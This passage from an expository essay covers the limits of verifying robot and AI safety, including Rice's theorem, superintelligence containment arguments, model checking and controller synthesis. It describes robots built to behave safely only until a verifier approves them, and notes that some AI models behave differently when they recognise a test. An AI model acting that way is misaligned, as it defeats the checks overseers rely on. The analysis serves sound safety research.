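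Connecting a robot to a server therefore makes the robot harder to verify. An examiner who has checked every row of the table still does not know when the signal will come, and has to analyse the server's software too. Servers also have limited memory, so a theorem about machines with unlimited memory describes real ones only approximately. Some questions that are undecidable for machines with unlimited memory are decidable when the memory is fixed.

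A robot may also be able to simulate a Turing machine without anyone having programmed one into it. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that a neural network only four units wide can do this exactly if its output is fed back as its next input. Verifying such a network gets harder the longer it is allowed to run, and with no time limit the problem is undecidable. Here too the unlimited tape is an idealisation, because four numbers between 0 and 1 can hold it only if they can have any number of digits, and a computer chip stores numbers with a fixed number of digits. But the result means that we cannot assume learned controllers are too simple in structure for the theorem to apply.

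### One robot, and the answer "don't know"

The theorem rules out any single procedure that decides the property for a whole family of robots. For one robot, a correct procedure trivially exists, because either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is correct. Likewise, for a manufacturer with ten models, some program that prints a fixed list of ten answers is correct. Somebody still has to find out what the correct answers are, and the theorem doesn't prevent that.

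For this reason, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen recommend "correctness by construction", in which engineers design a system so that its properties are verifiable, rather than building it first and hoping that a verifier can handle it. Hard-to-analyse robots remain possible, but engineers do not have to build them.

Rice's theorem limits procedures that must judge every program, and a proof of one mathematical statement does not have to supply such a procedure. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a machine-checked proof cannot settle whether P equals NP, the question whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quickly solvable. *Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model* (Buono, 2026) argues instead that the theorem indirectly blocks such a proof.

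The procedure must also always answer "yes" or "no". The theorem therefore does not rule out checkers like Astrée, which may answer "don't know". Such a checker will fail to reach a verdict on some robots, but the theorem does not determine how many. The checker can still be useful to a hospital choosing among three robots, because only one of them needs to pass.

### The engineer at the railway switch

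Other researchers have used the halting problem to argue that there are limits in principle to how moral or safe machines can be. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) presents one of the earlier arguments, in which a railway is installing an automatic switch. The engineer who wrote the software has a bad record but claims to have reformed. She delivers the unit and its source code in person. A robot guard must detain her if some input would make the software send a train onto a track where people are working, and release her otherwise.

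No program can make the right decision for every piece of software that the engineer might bring, even though one of the two decisions is right, the guard has all the information it needs, and nothing depends on chance.

This remains true even if she guarantees that her software always finishes quickly. As with time limits, the software can simulate another program, running more steps on longer inputs, and set the switch wrongly if that program halts during the simulation. The software is then safe on every input only if the other program never halts.

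Englert and colleagues conclude that AI systems cannot always act morally. This follows only if morality requires a correct verdict on all software. A guard could instead refuse to install software that comes without a proof of safety. Englert and colleagues recommend a similar rule, under which the producer of an intelligent machine must supply a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof before an authority approves the machine. A computer can always finish checking a proof it is given, even though no procedure can find one for every safe program. The rule would reject some safe software, but an honest engineer can write a version that she can prove safe.

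It is difficult to say how often the hard cases would arise, because there are infinitely many programs and the share of them with some feature depends on how one encodes programs as strings. Even "most programs" therefore has no obvious meaning. A government might present a war crime by an autonomous weapon as a mathematically unavoidable exception, but the theorem does not show that any particular weapon had to fail.

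### Can a superintelligence be contained?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the halting problem to machines that surpass the best human minds in practically every field. Its proof uses a program, HaltHarm, that takes a Turing machine and an input, runs the machine on that input, and then harms people. HaltHarm does harm exactly when the machine halts, so no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether harm will result. Fox's objection to Rice's theorem does not affect this proof, which relies on the halting problem directly.

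They define containment as a strategy that stops a program when it would harm people and otherwise lets it run. Such a strategy has to predict harm, so they conclude that a superintelligent machine cannot be contained. To extend the HaltHarm result to superintelligence, they assume that such a machine can simulate any Turing machine and has at least one harmful action available. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) accepts the proof with the qualification "but only for arbitrary programs".

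*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, makes this qualification its main objection. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, engineers can reason about the particular AI system they are building. CSER adds that they can design it not to execute arbitrary subroutines.

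The objection about particular programs is not quite enough by itself, because HaltHarm is a particular program. Its text is fixed and only its input varies, yet no procedure can decide which inputs lead to harm. A general-purpose robot that accepts new software from its users could raise the same difficulty. The objection also needs the point about design, which is that nobody has to build a robot that runs whatever it receives and then hurts somebody, as HaltHarm does.

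Alfonseca and colleagues' assumption is also weaker than it looks, because a machine can run arbitrary programs and still behave in a perfectly predictable way. For example, one of Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's idle robots may simulate any Turing machine, but it will never run anybody over, because the simulation isn't connected to the wheels. The same example counts against *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, which uses theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will display undecidable behaviour. That may be true of the computation inside the idle robot's processor, but the robot's physical behaviour is decidable.

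Alfonseca and colleagues consider formal verification but reject it for this purpose. They argue that it works only for restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligent machine would use a general programming language and take the state of the world as its input. They expect that, at best, people will have to accept a small but positive rate of error in judging whether a machine is harmful. That conclusion does not follow from undecidability, because a checker that can withhold approval can avoid approving harmful machines altogether, though it will reject some harmless ones. It may also be enough to restrict the part of the machine that controls its actions.

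### Systems that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) make a more optimistic proposal in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They define alignment as an AI system fulfilling its intended objectives. They assume somebody has already written a "judge", a program that approves or rejects each of the system's outputs given its input. They accept that no verifier can decide, for every AI system, whether the judge would approve all its outputs. They want engineers to start with a few components whose outputs the judge would provably always approve, and to combine them only in ways that preserve this property, instead of trying to verify arbitrary systems.

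This produces infinitely many provably aligned systems, which a computer could list. The list would leave out infinitely many other systems that would also pass, so it does not contradict the result that nobody can list all the compliant robots.

The components have to halt. A standard feed-forward neural network, in which data goes through a fixed series of layers, always does. If its input is L bits long, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and the judge could in principle check the output for each. Melo and colleagues prefer a method that needs less computation. They have the judge check each output while the system is in use, and replace any it rejects with a standard output it is known to accept.

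They write that a guarantee of halting makes alignment and other properties decidable. This is true of their network because its inputs have a fixed length, but halting alone is not enough. The railway software halts quickly on every input, but its inputs can be any length, and no procedure can decide in general whether any of them is dangerous. A robot that runs indefinitely poses the same problem because each pass ends on time but the number of passes is unlimited.

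Melo and colleagues recognise that an AI agent, which calls a network repeatedly, may never halt even though each call does. They suggest a counter, or some other built-in mechanism, that forces the whole system into a final state after a limited number of steps. They also acknowledge that a system that halts can still be misaligned. Halting makes it possible to decide whether the system is aligned, though sometimes only after an impractical amount of computing. Any such decision depends on the judge, whose definition they name as the main practical difficulty.

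### Systems that rewrite themselves

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reviews several more results of this kind. One, by Agarwal, is that whether a system satisfies an alignment property on all its inputs is undecidable for systems with the power of a Turing machine. For feed-forward networks the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. Großmann describes these as worst-case results that leave room for success with restricted systems, but considers a general guarantee under open-ended conditions unlikely.

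*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) replies to Melo and colleagues and is more pessimistic. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a single finite system can be verified, although this may take an impractical amount of computing. But a general AI that rewrites its own program could turn into any of infinitely many finite systems, and no procedure can certify a property across all of them.

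The paper's other main result is that no algorithm can decide, for every system with a valid safety certificate, whether the system will still be safe after it modifies itself. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of *remaining* safe under modification. According to Gumbau Mezquita, having a second AI supervise the first does not help, because a supervisor capable of the job would be just as hard to verify. The paper concludes that a lasting certificate is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

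That conclusion is too strong for a system that can modify only some of its parts. Suppose the hospital robot rewrites its route planner every night but cannot change the four rules that decide whether its wheels turn. Its behaviour may keep changing for years, but those rules will always prevent it from moving while the sensor reports a person ahead. Gumbau Mezquita would say this restriction sacrifices generality. It does, because the robot can never improve those four rules itself, though a hospital might consider that an advantage.

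## Why a finite test by an observer cannot settle it either

An examiner who watches a robot on a hospital ward instead of analysing its program cannot be sure how it will behave later, because two robots can behave identically until the test ends and differently afterwards. For example, a one-month trial could produce the same record for a robot that delivers medicines safely for ten years and one that does so for three months and then starts driving into people.

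Running more tests doesn't remove the problem. As Vaandrager and Melse (2024) point out in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, if the longest test has N inputs, a faulty machine can pass every test by matching its specification for N inputs and deviating only after that.

### Testing with a limit on memory

Testing can give certainty if the tester knows enough about the machine's memory. If the tester knows that the hospital robot has no memory, trying each of the eight situations once reveals the whole table. More generally, if the tester knows an upper limit on the number of states a machine has, a finite set of tests can show whether it behaves exactly as specified.

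The amount of testing needed rises very quickly with the number of states the machine might have. For one classic method, *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) puts it on the order of l² × n × pⁿ⁻ˡ⁺¹, where l is the number of states in the specification, n is the largest number of states the machine could have, and p is the number of possible inputs. The hospital robot's specification has one state and eight inputs, so the formula gives 128 if the robot might have two states. But each yes/no variable in a program's memory can double the number of states. With ten such variables, the robot could have 1,024 states, and the formula gives a number with more than 900 digits. Vaandrager and Melse add that a tester who cannot see inside a machine usually has no sensible way to justify a small value of n.

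They propose a different assumption, that every state of the machine is at most a few inputs away from the end of some scenario on the tester's list. This allows for many more hidden states, and they proved that two established ways of generating tests catch every fault when it holds. The assumption does not cover a robot that turns reckless only if its first twenty situations match a secret sequence. There are about 10¹⁸ possible sequences. At ten passes per second, each attempt takes two seconds, so trying them all would take about 73 billion years.

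Testers who cannot rule out violations can still search for them efficiently. In *black-box checking*, software builds a model of a machine from its responses and uses model checking to look for a violation in the model. It then tests whether the real machine produces the same violation. If it does, the fault is genuine. Otherwise, the software corrects the model and continues.

Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, evaluated black-box checking on 77 models of real communication software and controllers. Where the learning software could learn the complete model, checking the unfinished models along the way found violations with 3.4% of the queries needed to check only the final model. On a difficult set of industrial benchmarks, the method found 94% of the violations. But they say that testers can never be sure a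 learned model is correct without strong and typically unrealistic assumptions, such as a limit on the number of states.

### What reading the program adds

An examiner who can read the program's code may be able to prove properties that no test could, as with the hospital robot's eight-row table. A general procedure, which has to work for every program, gains much less from reading the code.

*On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute* (Hoyrup and Rojas, 2014) cites a theorem by Kreisel, Lacombe, Shoenfield and Ceitin about programs that produce an answer for every input. If a procedure can decide a behavioural property of all such programs by reading their text, another procedure can decide it just by running them. A robot's program is similar, because it produces an action after every finite sequence of situations. Reading the text might still save time.

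Hoyrup and Rojas proved that, in a wide range of settings, the only useful information a procedure can get from a program's text but not from running the program is an upper limit on the length of the shortest program with the same behaviour. With this limit, a procedure can sometimes confirm a property that it could not confirm by running the program alone.

Limits on program length and on the number of states both leave finitely many candidates, but only a limit on states lets the tester calculate, in general, how long two different candidates can look the same. The reckless robot from the proof of Theorem 1 looks like a permanently idle robot until the Turing machine *e* halts. If the tester could calculate the longest possible wait from the program's length, running *e* for that long would show whether it ever halts, which would solve the undecidable halting problem.

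### A robot that waits for approval

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also considered a *verifier* that can read the robot's complete program and test the robot in rounds. In each round, the verifier can present any situation that the robot could meet at that point, and the robot responds. After finitely many rounds, the verifier stops and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the robot has the property. The robot can follow the verifier's progress, including its final answer.

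They require the verifier to give the same answer whichever test it chooses. They call this requirement strong, but any verifier that is always right meets it, because the robot either has the property or lacks it.

Their Theorem 2 states that, for any regular and non-trivial property, no such verifier is right about every robot. Take the property "never moves while the sensor reports a person ahead", and a robot with this program:

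1. Idle until the verifier answers "yes".
2. After a "yes", move in every pass, whatever the sensors report.

If the verifier answers "yes", the robot drives off. Somebody may be in the way, so the robot violates the property and the answer was wrong. If the verifier answers "no", it would also have answered "no" after any other test. The robot therefore never receives a "yes", so it stays idle forever and satisfies the property, which means "no" was wrong too.

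For the property "alerts a nurse whenever someone calls for help", the robot instead follows its four normal rules until it receives a "yes", then idles forever. These are the same two combinations as in the proof of Theorem 1, except that the verdict replaces the halting of e.

This robot only has to remember whether it has received a "yes", so it doesn't need the power of a Turing machine. The verifier would fail even if it were something other than an algorithm, such as a panel of experts or an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. It can understand the two-line program perfectly and know what the robot will do after either answer, but neither answer is correct.

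Rummens and Cuypers (2009) analyse the same difficulty in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*. In their example, a predictor must announce whether someone will choose 0 or 1, and that person learns of the announcement and does the opposite. A correct prediction P would have to satisfy P = not-P. If the predictor announces 0 by default, everyone, including the predictor, can work out that the person will choose 1, but announcing 1 would have led the person to choose 0. This does not require free will, since a simple machine can output the opposite of whichever number it receives.

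The theorem is less worrying for a hospital than it sounds, because the wrong "no" does little harm. The robot complies only because the verifier will never approve it, so a hospital would be right to refuse it. The proof also assumes that a false "yes" can never reach the robot. If someone could send one, the robot could drive into people, and "no" would be correct.

### Predicting a robot's message

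In their 2021 report, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann reached a similar result for robots that send each other instructions. An observer has full access to the programs and current data of two robots, a sender and a receiver. The observer uses a *module*, which can be any kind of tool, to judge whether the sender's message will have some property, such as being ethical. The module must always answer "yes" or "no".

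The proof concerns a list of exceptional situations, such as being in an operating theatre or approaching a traffic light, in which the receiver may have to choose between an action the observer approves of and one the observer does not. In these situations, the message may depend on the receiver's program, internal state and surroundings, but not on anything else in the sender's memory. The module therefore gives the same answer whether the observer or the sender consults it.

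Suppose a hospital robot reaches a junction where the left corridor is clear and a patient is lying in the right one. Another robot can tell it to go left, which the observer considers ethical, or right, which the observer does not. The sender's program has these steps:

1. Check that the receiver's program is no longer than the sender's own.
2. Ask the module whether a robot with the receiver's program would send this receiver an ethical message.
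3. If the module answers "yes", send "go right". If it answers "no", send "go left".

When both robots have this program, step 2 queries the module about the message that the sender is about to choose. The module is wrong either way, because a "yes" makes the message unethical and a "no" makes it ethical.

Because the argument does not use the halting problem, the robots don't need unlimited memory, but they must be able to use the module. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann call a module feasible at robot scale if every call finishes within limits on time and memory that depend only on the size of its inputs. Step 1 keeps these inputs small enough for the sender to handle. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann conclude that no feasible module is always right, even for robots with bounded memory. This does not rule out an always-right module that needs more computing than a robot can manage. They also prove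 that if robots have no memory limit, no module of any kind is always right.

They acknowledge that the result depends on several idealisations. Programmers must be able to combine parts of robot programs, and the sender must have access to the receiver's program and internal state. They consider this access realistic. It might be unusual between competing manufacturers' robots, but the contradiction needs only two robots with the same program. They also say nothing would prevent a robot from using the module. A hospital could try to prevent this by keeping the module on a computer that the robots cannot reach.

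They advise lawmakers to write rules for robots that leave no room for meaningful differences of opinion. Their examples of well-designed rules include the rules of chess and a rule that a vehicle must always put its passengers' survival first. But the theorem still applies to clear rules. Under their definition, a property is non-trivial if the sender could send one message that satisfies it and another that violates it. A vehicle can still advise another vehicle to sacrifice its passengers, however clearly the law forbids this. The property becomes trivial only if the sender can no longer send one of the two kinds of message.

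Chess also shows how narrow the result is, since anyone who knows the rules can tell whether a move they see is legal. The module has a harder task because it must predict the message from the programs. An observer who waits for the message and reads "go right" can judge it correctly, and the sender can no longer change it.

### If the verdict stays secret

Both proofs require the verdict to influence the robot. In Theorem 2, the robot has to detect a "yes". If only the hospital receives the verdict, the robot cannot react to it, and nobody can build the robot on which the contradiction depends. A verifier that is always right then exists, at least mathematically. It could look up each robot program in a complete list of programs and their correct answers. No algorithm can produce this list, but Theorem 2 was meant to exclude verifiers of every kind, so it needs the robot to learn the verdict.

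Secrecy may be difficult to maintain. If hospitals use only approved robots, a robot working on a ward can infer that it was approved, unless the test looked exactly the same to its sensors. And if the verifier is a program, the manufacturer could install a copy in the robot, which could then work out the verdict on itself a few steps at a time. Rummens and Cuypers discuss an older version of their paradox, by Michael Scriven, that works this way. Nobody reveals the prediction, but the person it is about has the same information and abilities as the predictor, and so can make the prediction too.

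Theorem 1 does not depend on any of this, because nobody's opinion of the robot affects whether e halts. Even an examiner who works in secret has no algorithm that is right about every robot.

### Verdicts that use chance

These impossibility results concern deterministic verifiers and modules, which always give the same answer in the same circumstances. A verifier that answers at random can partly avoid the limit in Theorem 2. Suppose that, for the robot that waits for approval, it answers "no" 99% of the time and "yes" 1% of the time. The robot violates the property because it could receive a "yes" and then drive into someone. "No" is therefore the correct answer, and the verifier gives it 99% of the time. The verifier cannot reduce its error to zero, because if it never answered "yes", the robot would satisfy the property and "no" would always be wrong.

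A manufacturer could submit the same reckless robot a hundred times and have a 63% chance of at least one approval, which would be enough to release it. To prevent this, the hospital would have to keep a record of earlier refusals.

Randomness is less useful for judging messages. Suppose the module returns "ethical" with probability p, independently each time, and the observer and the sender each consult it once. Since the sender does the opposite of the answer it receives, the observer's answer is correct only if it differs from the sender's. The probability of this is 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half, so the observer does no better than by tossing a coin.

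Theorem 1 also applies to randomised algorithms. Suppose a randomised program always finished and, for every robot, gave the correct answer with probability above one half. A deterministic program could then try every possible sequence of coin tosses and take the majority answer. That program would decide the property for every robot, which Theorem 1 rules out.

### Statistical evidence

A hospital might settle for a statistical claim, for example that the robot causes an incident on fewer than 1% of days. If the true rate were 1% and the days were independent, the chance of 300 days without an incident would be about 5%, so such a record is decent evidence that the rate is lower.

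*Black-box Testing Liveness Properties of Partially Observable Stochastic Systems* (2023) shows that statistical testing can work even when the tester sees only a system's outputs and knows neither its size nor the probabilities that govern it. The tester must, however, be able to restart the system. For a robot, a restart would have to erase everything it had learned about the test, including any "yes" it had received, or the next run would not be a fresh start.

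The hospital's calculation also assumes that days after the test resemble days during it. The robot that waits for approval breaks this assumption by design, and researchers have found that some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. The hospital could inspect the robot on random days throughout its service, without letting it detect the inspections. These inspections might still miss a robot that turns reckless only after a very rare sequence of situations. The estimate of fewer than 1% of days could be correct for that robot, but it would not show that it *never* moves while a person is ahead.

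## What can be decided before a robot is deployed

The proof that no procedure can judge every robot assumes that robots can simulate any Turing machine for as long as it runs. If a robot has a fixed amount of memory, or the hospital asks only about a fixed number of passes, a procedure can always find the right answer. Engineers can also prove properties of particular designs outside these limits, or generate a program directly from its specification. Each of these methods has a limitation, usually an assumption that somebody has to check.

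### Robots with a fixed amount of memory

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen point out that their question is decidable if finite automata can describe both the robot's behaviour and the runs that the property allows. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory.

Engineers often write such properties in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), whose formulas are true or false of a whole run. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic:

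- G p means that p holds in this pass and in every later one.
- F p means that p holds in this pass or in some later one.
- X p means that p holds in the next pass.
- p U q means that q holds in this pass or a later one, and p holds in every pass before that.

"Never moves while a person is ahead" becomes G(P → ¬move), where P means "a person is ahead", → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". "Every call for help is eventually followed by an alert" becomes G(H → F alert), where H means "there is a call for help".

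The formula that forbids the robot from moving while a person is ahead is a *safety property*, which means that every violation shows at some finite point in a run. Here, that point is the pass in which the robot moves. The formula that requires an alert is a *liveness property*, which means that no finite part of a run can violate it, because a missing alert may still come in a later pass.

To see how a model checker handles "eventually", suppose the hospital wants its robot to stop before it alerts anyone. The new program has four modes (drive, wait, brake and alert), and the robot moves only in drive. In each pass, the program reads the three signals and sets its mode by the first rule that applies.

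1. If the last mode was brake, alert.
2. If someone is calling for help, brake if the last mode was drive, and otherwise alert.
3. If a person is ahead or the door is closed, wait.
4. Otherwise, drive.

Each state of the model combines one of four modes with one of eight sensor situations, which gives 32 states. Only 16 can occur; for example, the robot never drives with a person ahead. Any of the eight situations may come next, so each state has eight possible successors.

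The model checker searches for a violation, so it starts from the negated formula, F(H ∧ G ¬alert), which means that at some point someone calls for help and no alert comes in that pass or any later one. The tool turns this formula into an automaton with two states, "watching" and "unanswered". It starts in "watching" and may stay there whatever happens. In any pass with a call and no alert, it may switch to "unanswered", where it can stay only as long as no alert comes. A run violates the requirement exactly when the automaton can stay in "unanswered" forever. This is a *Büchi automaton*, which accepts an infinite run if it can pass through a marked state infinitely often.

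Pairing each state of the robot with each state of the automaton gives 64 combined states. An infinite path must repeat some of these states, so a violating run exists exactly when some path from the start reaches a loop in "unanswered". A computer can search 64 states for such a loop almost instantly, and the search always ends.

In this program, a call gets an immediate alert unless it arrives while the robot is driving. In that case the robot brakes, and rule 1 forces an alert in the next pass. The automaton therefore has no loop that stays in "unanswered", which proves the property for every infinite run.

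Suppose a programmer moves the check for a person ahead so that it runs before rule 2. The model checker then finds a single-state loop in which the robot waits while a person ahead calls for help. If that person is a patient who has collapsed, the robot keeps waiting for the patient to move out of the way. Assuming that nobody stays ahead forever would not help, because the patient might stop calling before being carried away. The Care-O-bot's fridge-door property failed for a similar reason, since answering the doorbell had priority.

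The original program passes the check, but the formula would also hold if the alert came a year later or responded to somebody else's call. The hospital could add a deadline by writing G(H → (alert ∨ X alert)), where ∨ means "or". This requires an alert in the same pass or the next one, and it is a safety property because a missed deadline can be detected as soon as the next pass ends.

*RoboCert* (Windsor and Cavalcanti, 2022) lets engineers who don't know temporal logic express such properties by drawing diagrams of messages, which software translates for a model checker. In one example, a robot must turn when it receives an obstacle signal. The basic diagram requires a turn only after the program has accepted the signal, so a program that ignores the signal for an hour would pass. Engineers can rule this out by marking the signal "hot", which means that the program must be ready to accept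 it at any time.

Model checking requires engineers to build a model of the system. Every additional yes/no variable can double the number of states, so they leave out whatever they think is irrelevant, and the proof does not cover mistakes in that judgement. Someone must also make sure that the program on the robot behaves like the model.

### A fixed number of passes

If the hospital asks only about the first K passes, a computer could answer by simulating every possible sequence of those passes, even for a robot with unlimited memory. But a hundred passes allow 8¹⁰⁰ sequences, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is far too many to simulate.

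*Bounded model checking* describes all the runs at once as a logic puzzle instead of listing them. For 100 passes, the puzzle has 300 yes/no variables for the sensor signals and some more for the robot's modes. The program's rules become constraints that link these variables, and another constraint requires a violation. A solver then looks for values that satisfy all the constraints.

Suppose the solver tests whether the four-mode robot could drive in pass 57 with a person ahead. Rule 4 permits driving only if rule 3 does not apply, so nobody can be ahead, which is a contradiction. Because the contradiction doesn't depend on any of the other 299 signals, this one step rules out a violation in pass 57 for all of the roughly 10⁹⁰ runs that have a person ahead then. When a contradiction takes longer to appear, the solver records which choices caused it and never tries that combination again.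 An *SMT solver* ("satisfiability modulo theories") also handles arithmetic, so the problem can include positions and battery levels.

For a small model, a bounded check can settle whether a safety property always holds. The shortest path to a bad state never visits the same state twice, so if the 32-state robot can reach a bad state, it can do so within 32 passes. For larger programs, the number of passes required may be unknown or too high to check. The guarantee then covers only the passes checked, so a check of 100 passes at ten passes per second covers ten seconds of operation.

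Englert and colleagues showed with the railway switch that limiting computing time alone would not be enough. The length of the input must also be limited, which for a robot means limiting the number of passes.

*Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, 2026) uses an SMT solver to check a drone's flight rules in many possible surroundings at once. The drone moves through a three-dimensional grid, one cell per step, and each move uses battery power. It heads straight for its destination, climbs if an obstacle is in the way, and steps sideways at the edge of a no-fly zone. These rules are fixed, but the positions and sizes of the obstacles and zones can vary within given ranges. The solver searches for any surroundings within those ranges in which the drone would break a safety rule or fail to land at its destination in time.

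They tested grids with 25 to 125 cells per side, one to four obstacles and one to four no-fly zones. In one check on the 100-cell grid, with two obstacles, one zone and a limit of 14 steps, the solver took 0.41 seconds to find a zone that the drone would fly into. They report that all 3,526 checks on that grid with obstacles near the flight path found a violation, while none of the 3,643 checks with obstacles away from the path did. A few checks on other grids ran out of time, but the slowest of the rest took about 16 seconds.

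The violations are more informative than the proofs because each one describes specific surroundings in which the drone fails, which an engineer can use to improve the rules. In the proof that Ul Ain and colleagues describe in detail, the drone could not have hit anything, whatever its avoidance rules were, because it never goes beyond row 28 of the grid and the ranges put every obstacle and no-fly zone in row 38 or higher. The model also assumes that obstacles stand still, and it checks for collisions only at grid points, so a real drone could hit something between two points.

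### Robots that take time to stop

A grid can't represent the half metre that a robot rolls while it brakes. In *Towards a Two-layer Framework for Verifying Autonomous Vehicles*, Gu, Marinescu and colleagues therefore use two models for a driverless wheel loader on building sites. For route planning, they propose a grid that a model checker could search exhaustively. A second, more realistic model describes the loader's movement with differential equations and includes obstacles that appear unexpectedly. They simulate many runs of this model to estimate the probability of a violation within a limited time, which can't guarantee that no violation will occur.

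It is possible to keep the certainty by proving a theorem about the equations. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, did this for wheeled robots. Their logic combines a program's decisions with continuous motion. No procedure can decide every question of this kind, but they only had to prove theorems about one family of designs. The basic theorem for moving obstacles makes these assumptions:

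- The robot starts from a standstill and drives forward along curves.
- It accelerates at no more than A, and it can always brake at a rate of b.
- Its program runs at least once every ε seconds.
- Obstacles may move in any direction, but never faster than V.
- The robot knows its own position and speed, and the position of the nearest obstacle.

The robot may brake at any time. If its speed is v, it may accelerate or choose a new curve only if its distance from every obstacle is more than

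v²/2b + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V)).

The first term is the robot's braking distance. The second, Vv/b, is how much closer an obstacle could come during the v/b seconds of braking. The rest allows for the delay before the program can react again. In that time the robot may speed up while the obstacle keeps approaching, and the robot then has to brake from a higher speed.

Suppose the hospital robot travels at 1 metre per second, accelerates and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and runs its program every 0.05 seconds. It needs about 0.60 metres of clearance among stationary obstacles, and about 1.70 metres if people may approach at 1 metre per second.

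The proof uses an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Here, the invariant is that whenever the robot is moving, every obstacle is more than v²/2b + Vv/b away, so the robot can still stop in time. This is true at the start because the robot is standing still. Braking keeps it true, and the rule for accelerating ensures it will still be true when the program next runs. It therefore always holds, whatever paths the obstacles take and for all values of A, b, ε and V. A program called KeYmaera checked the proof.

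The theorem guarantees only that the robot never touches anything while it is moving. A person can still walk into it after it has stopped, and it may have stopped directly in front of someone who is running. Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem in which the robot also leaves others enough room to stop, provided they try to. This adds the distance a person covers while reacting and slowing down. For someone who takes half a second to react and slows at 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs about 2.45 metres instead of 1.70.

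They also proved versions for imperfect sensors and brakes. If the robot's estimate of its position may be off by 10 centimetres, the robot needs 10 centimetres more distance. If a wet floor can halve its braking power, the required distance grows from 1.70 metres to about 3.30. A robot that cannot see behind itself must always be able to stop within the area it can see, and it is not responsible for anything that hits it from outside that area.

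These margins make the robot slow. When it passes through a door with the frame 25 centimetres away, its speed limit is 0.61 metres per second if nothing around it moves, and about 0.12 metres per second if something that close could move at 1 metre per second. Under this rule, a faster robot with a slower program, among faster obstacles, could not go through the door.

A robot can stay safe by never moving, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved that their robots can make progress. On a straight path without obstacles, the robot can reach its goal and never overshoots it, provided the goal area is long enough to stop in. To prove that the robot can cross a junction shared with another vehicle, they had to assume that the other vehicle keeps moving at some minimum speed and never turns back, since it could otherwise block the junction forever.

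*MIT's drone brain neutralizes hazards in disaster zones* (Kardoudi, 2026) reports on SANDO, a more recent system that builds a safe flight corridor around the possible future movements of hazards and guarantees that a drone avoids them, without needing a map in advance. The guarantee presumably ends if debris moves in a way the planner had ruled out.

### Generating the program from the formula

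Wiedermann and van Leeuwen recommend correctness by construction, and its most direct form is *reactive synthesis*. An engineer writes the specification, and a tool either produces a controller that satisfies it or reports that none exists.

The tool treats the task as a game. At each step, the environment chooses the sensor readings and the controller responds with an action. The controller has to satisfy the specification whatever the environment does. For a safety property, the tool first removes every state that violates it. It then removes every state in which some sensor reading would leave the robot with no action that avoids the removed states, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. If the starting state remains, the controller can satisfy the property by choosing actions that keep the robot within the remaining states.

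Synthesis can also be useful when it reports that no controller exists. Suppose that, after its experience with the emergency bed, the hospital adds a bed sensor and a rule that the robot must leave a doorway within ten seconds of a bed's arrival, but keeps the old rule that the robot never moves while a person is ahead. No program can satisfy both rules if the staff with the bed are standing in front of the robot. Synthesis would reveal the conflict before anyone wrote code, and the hospital would then have to decide which rule to change.

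Most useful specifications also need assumptions about the environment. No controller can guarantee that medicines will keep arriving if people may stand in the corridor forever. GR(1), short for General Reactivity (1), is a common format for adding such assumptions. Besides rules for each pass, a GR(1) specification requires the robot to do certain things again and again if the environment does certain other things again and again. For example, if the corridor keeps becoming free, the robot must keep making deliveries.

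A specification in this "if … then" format is true whenever its first part is false, so a controller can also satisfy it by making the assumption fail. If the model allows this, the robot could corner a patient at the end of a corridor so that the way ahead never becomes free, and would then satisfy the specification without making any deliveries. Engineers have to look for such solutions and add rules against them.

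Hadas Kress-Gazit, Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas applied this kind of synthesis to robots in a 2009 paper, "Temporal-logic-based reactive mission and motion planning". In their approach, engineers divide the map into regions and describe the task in temporal logic. The synthesised controller chooses the next region, and separate motion controllers drive the robot there. The guarantee for the whole robot therefore also depends on the motion controllers.

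According to the survey by Luckcuck and colleagues, other researchers have used synthesis for search-and-rescue missions and for a driverless car in a city. The LTLMoP tool can produce a new controller when a robot discovers unknown parts of a building, while keeping track of which tasks the robot has finished. Mitsch and colleagues note that this work guarantees, for example, that the robot visits all the rooms, but does not deal with avoiding obstacles on the way.

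### How much computing these methods need

A decidable problem can still be too hard to solve in practice. Computer scientists group problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the input size, n. Growth is polynomial if it is at most proportional to a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and exponential if it is more like 2ⁿ.

| Problem | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
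| Finding a controller for a GR(1) specification | polynomial time in the number of states |
| Finding an input that makes a ReLU network violate a simple property | NP-complete |
| Checking a finite model against an LTL formula | PSPACE-complete |
| Checking simple properties of a certain kind of transformer | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Finding a controller for any LTL formula | doubly exponential time |
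| Deciding a regular, non-trivial property for every robot program | undecidable |

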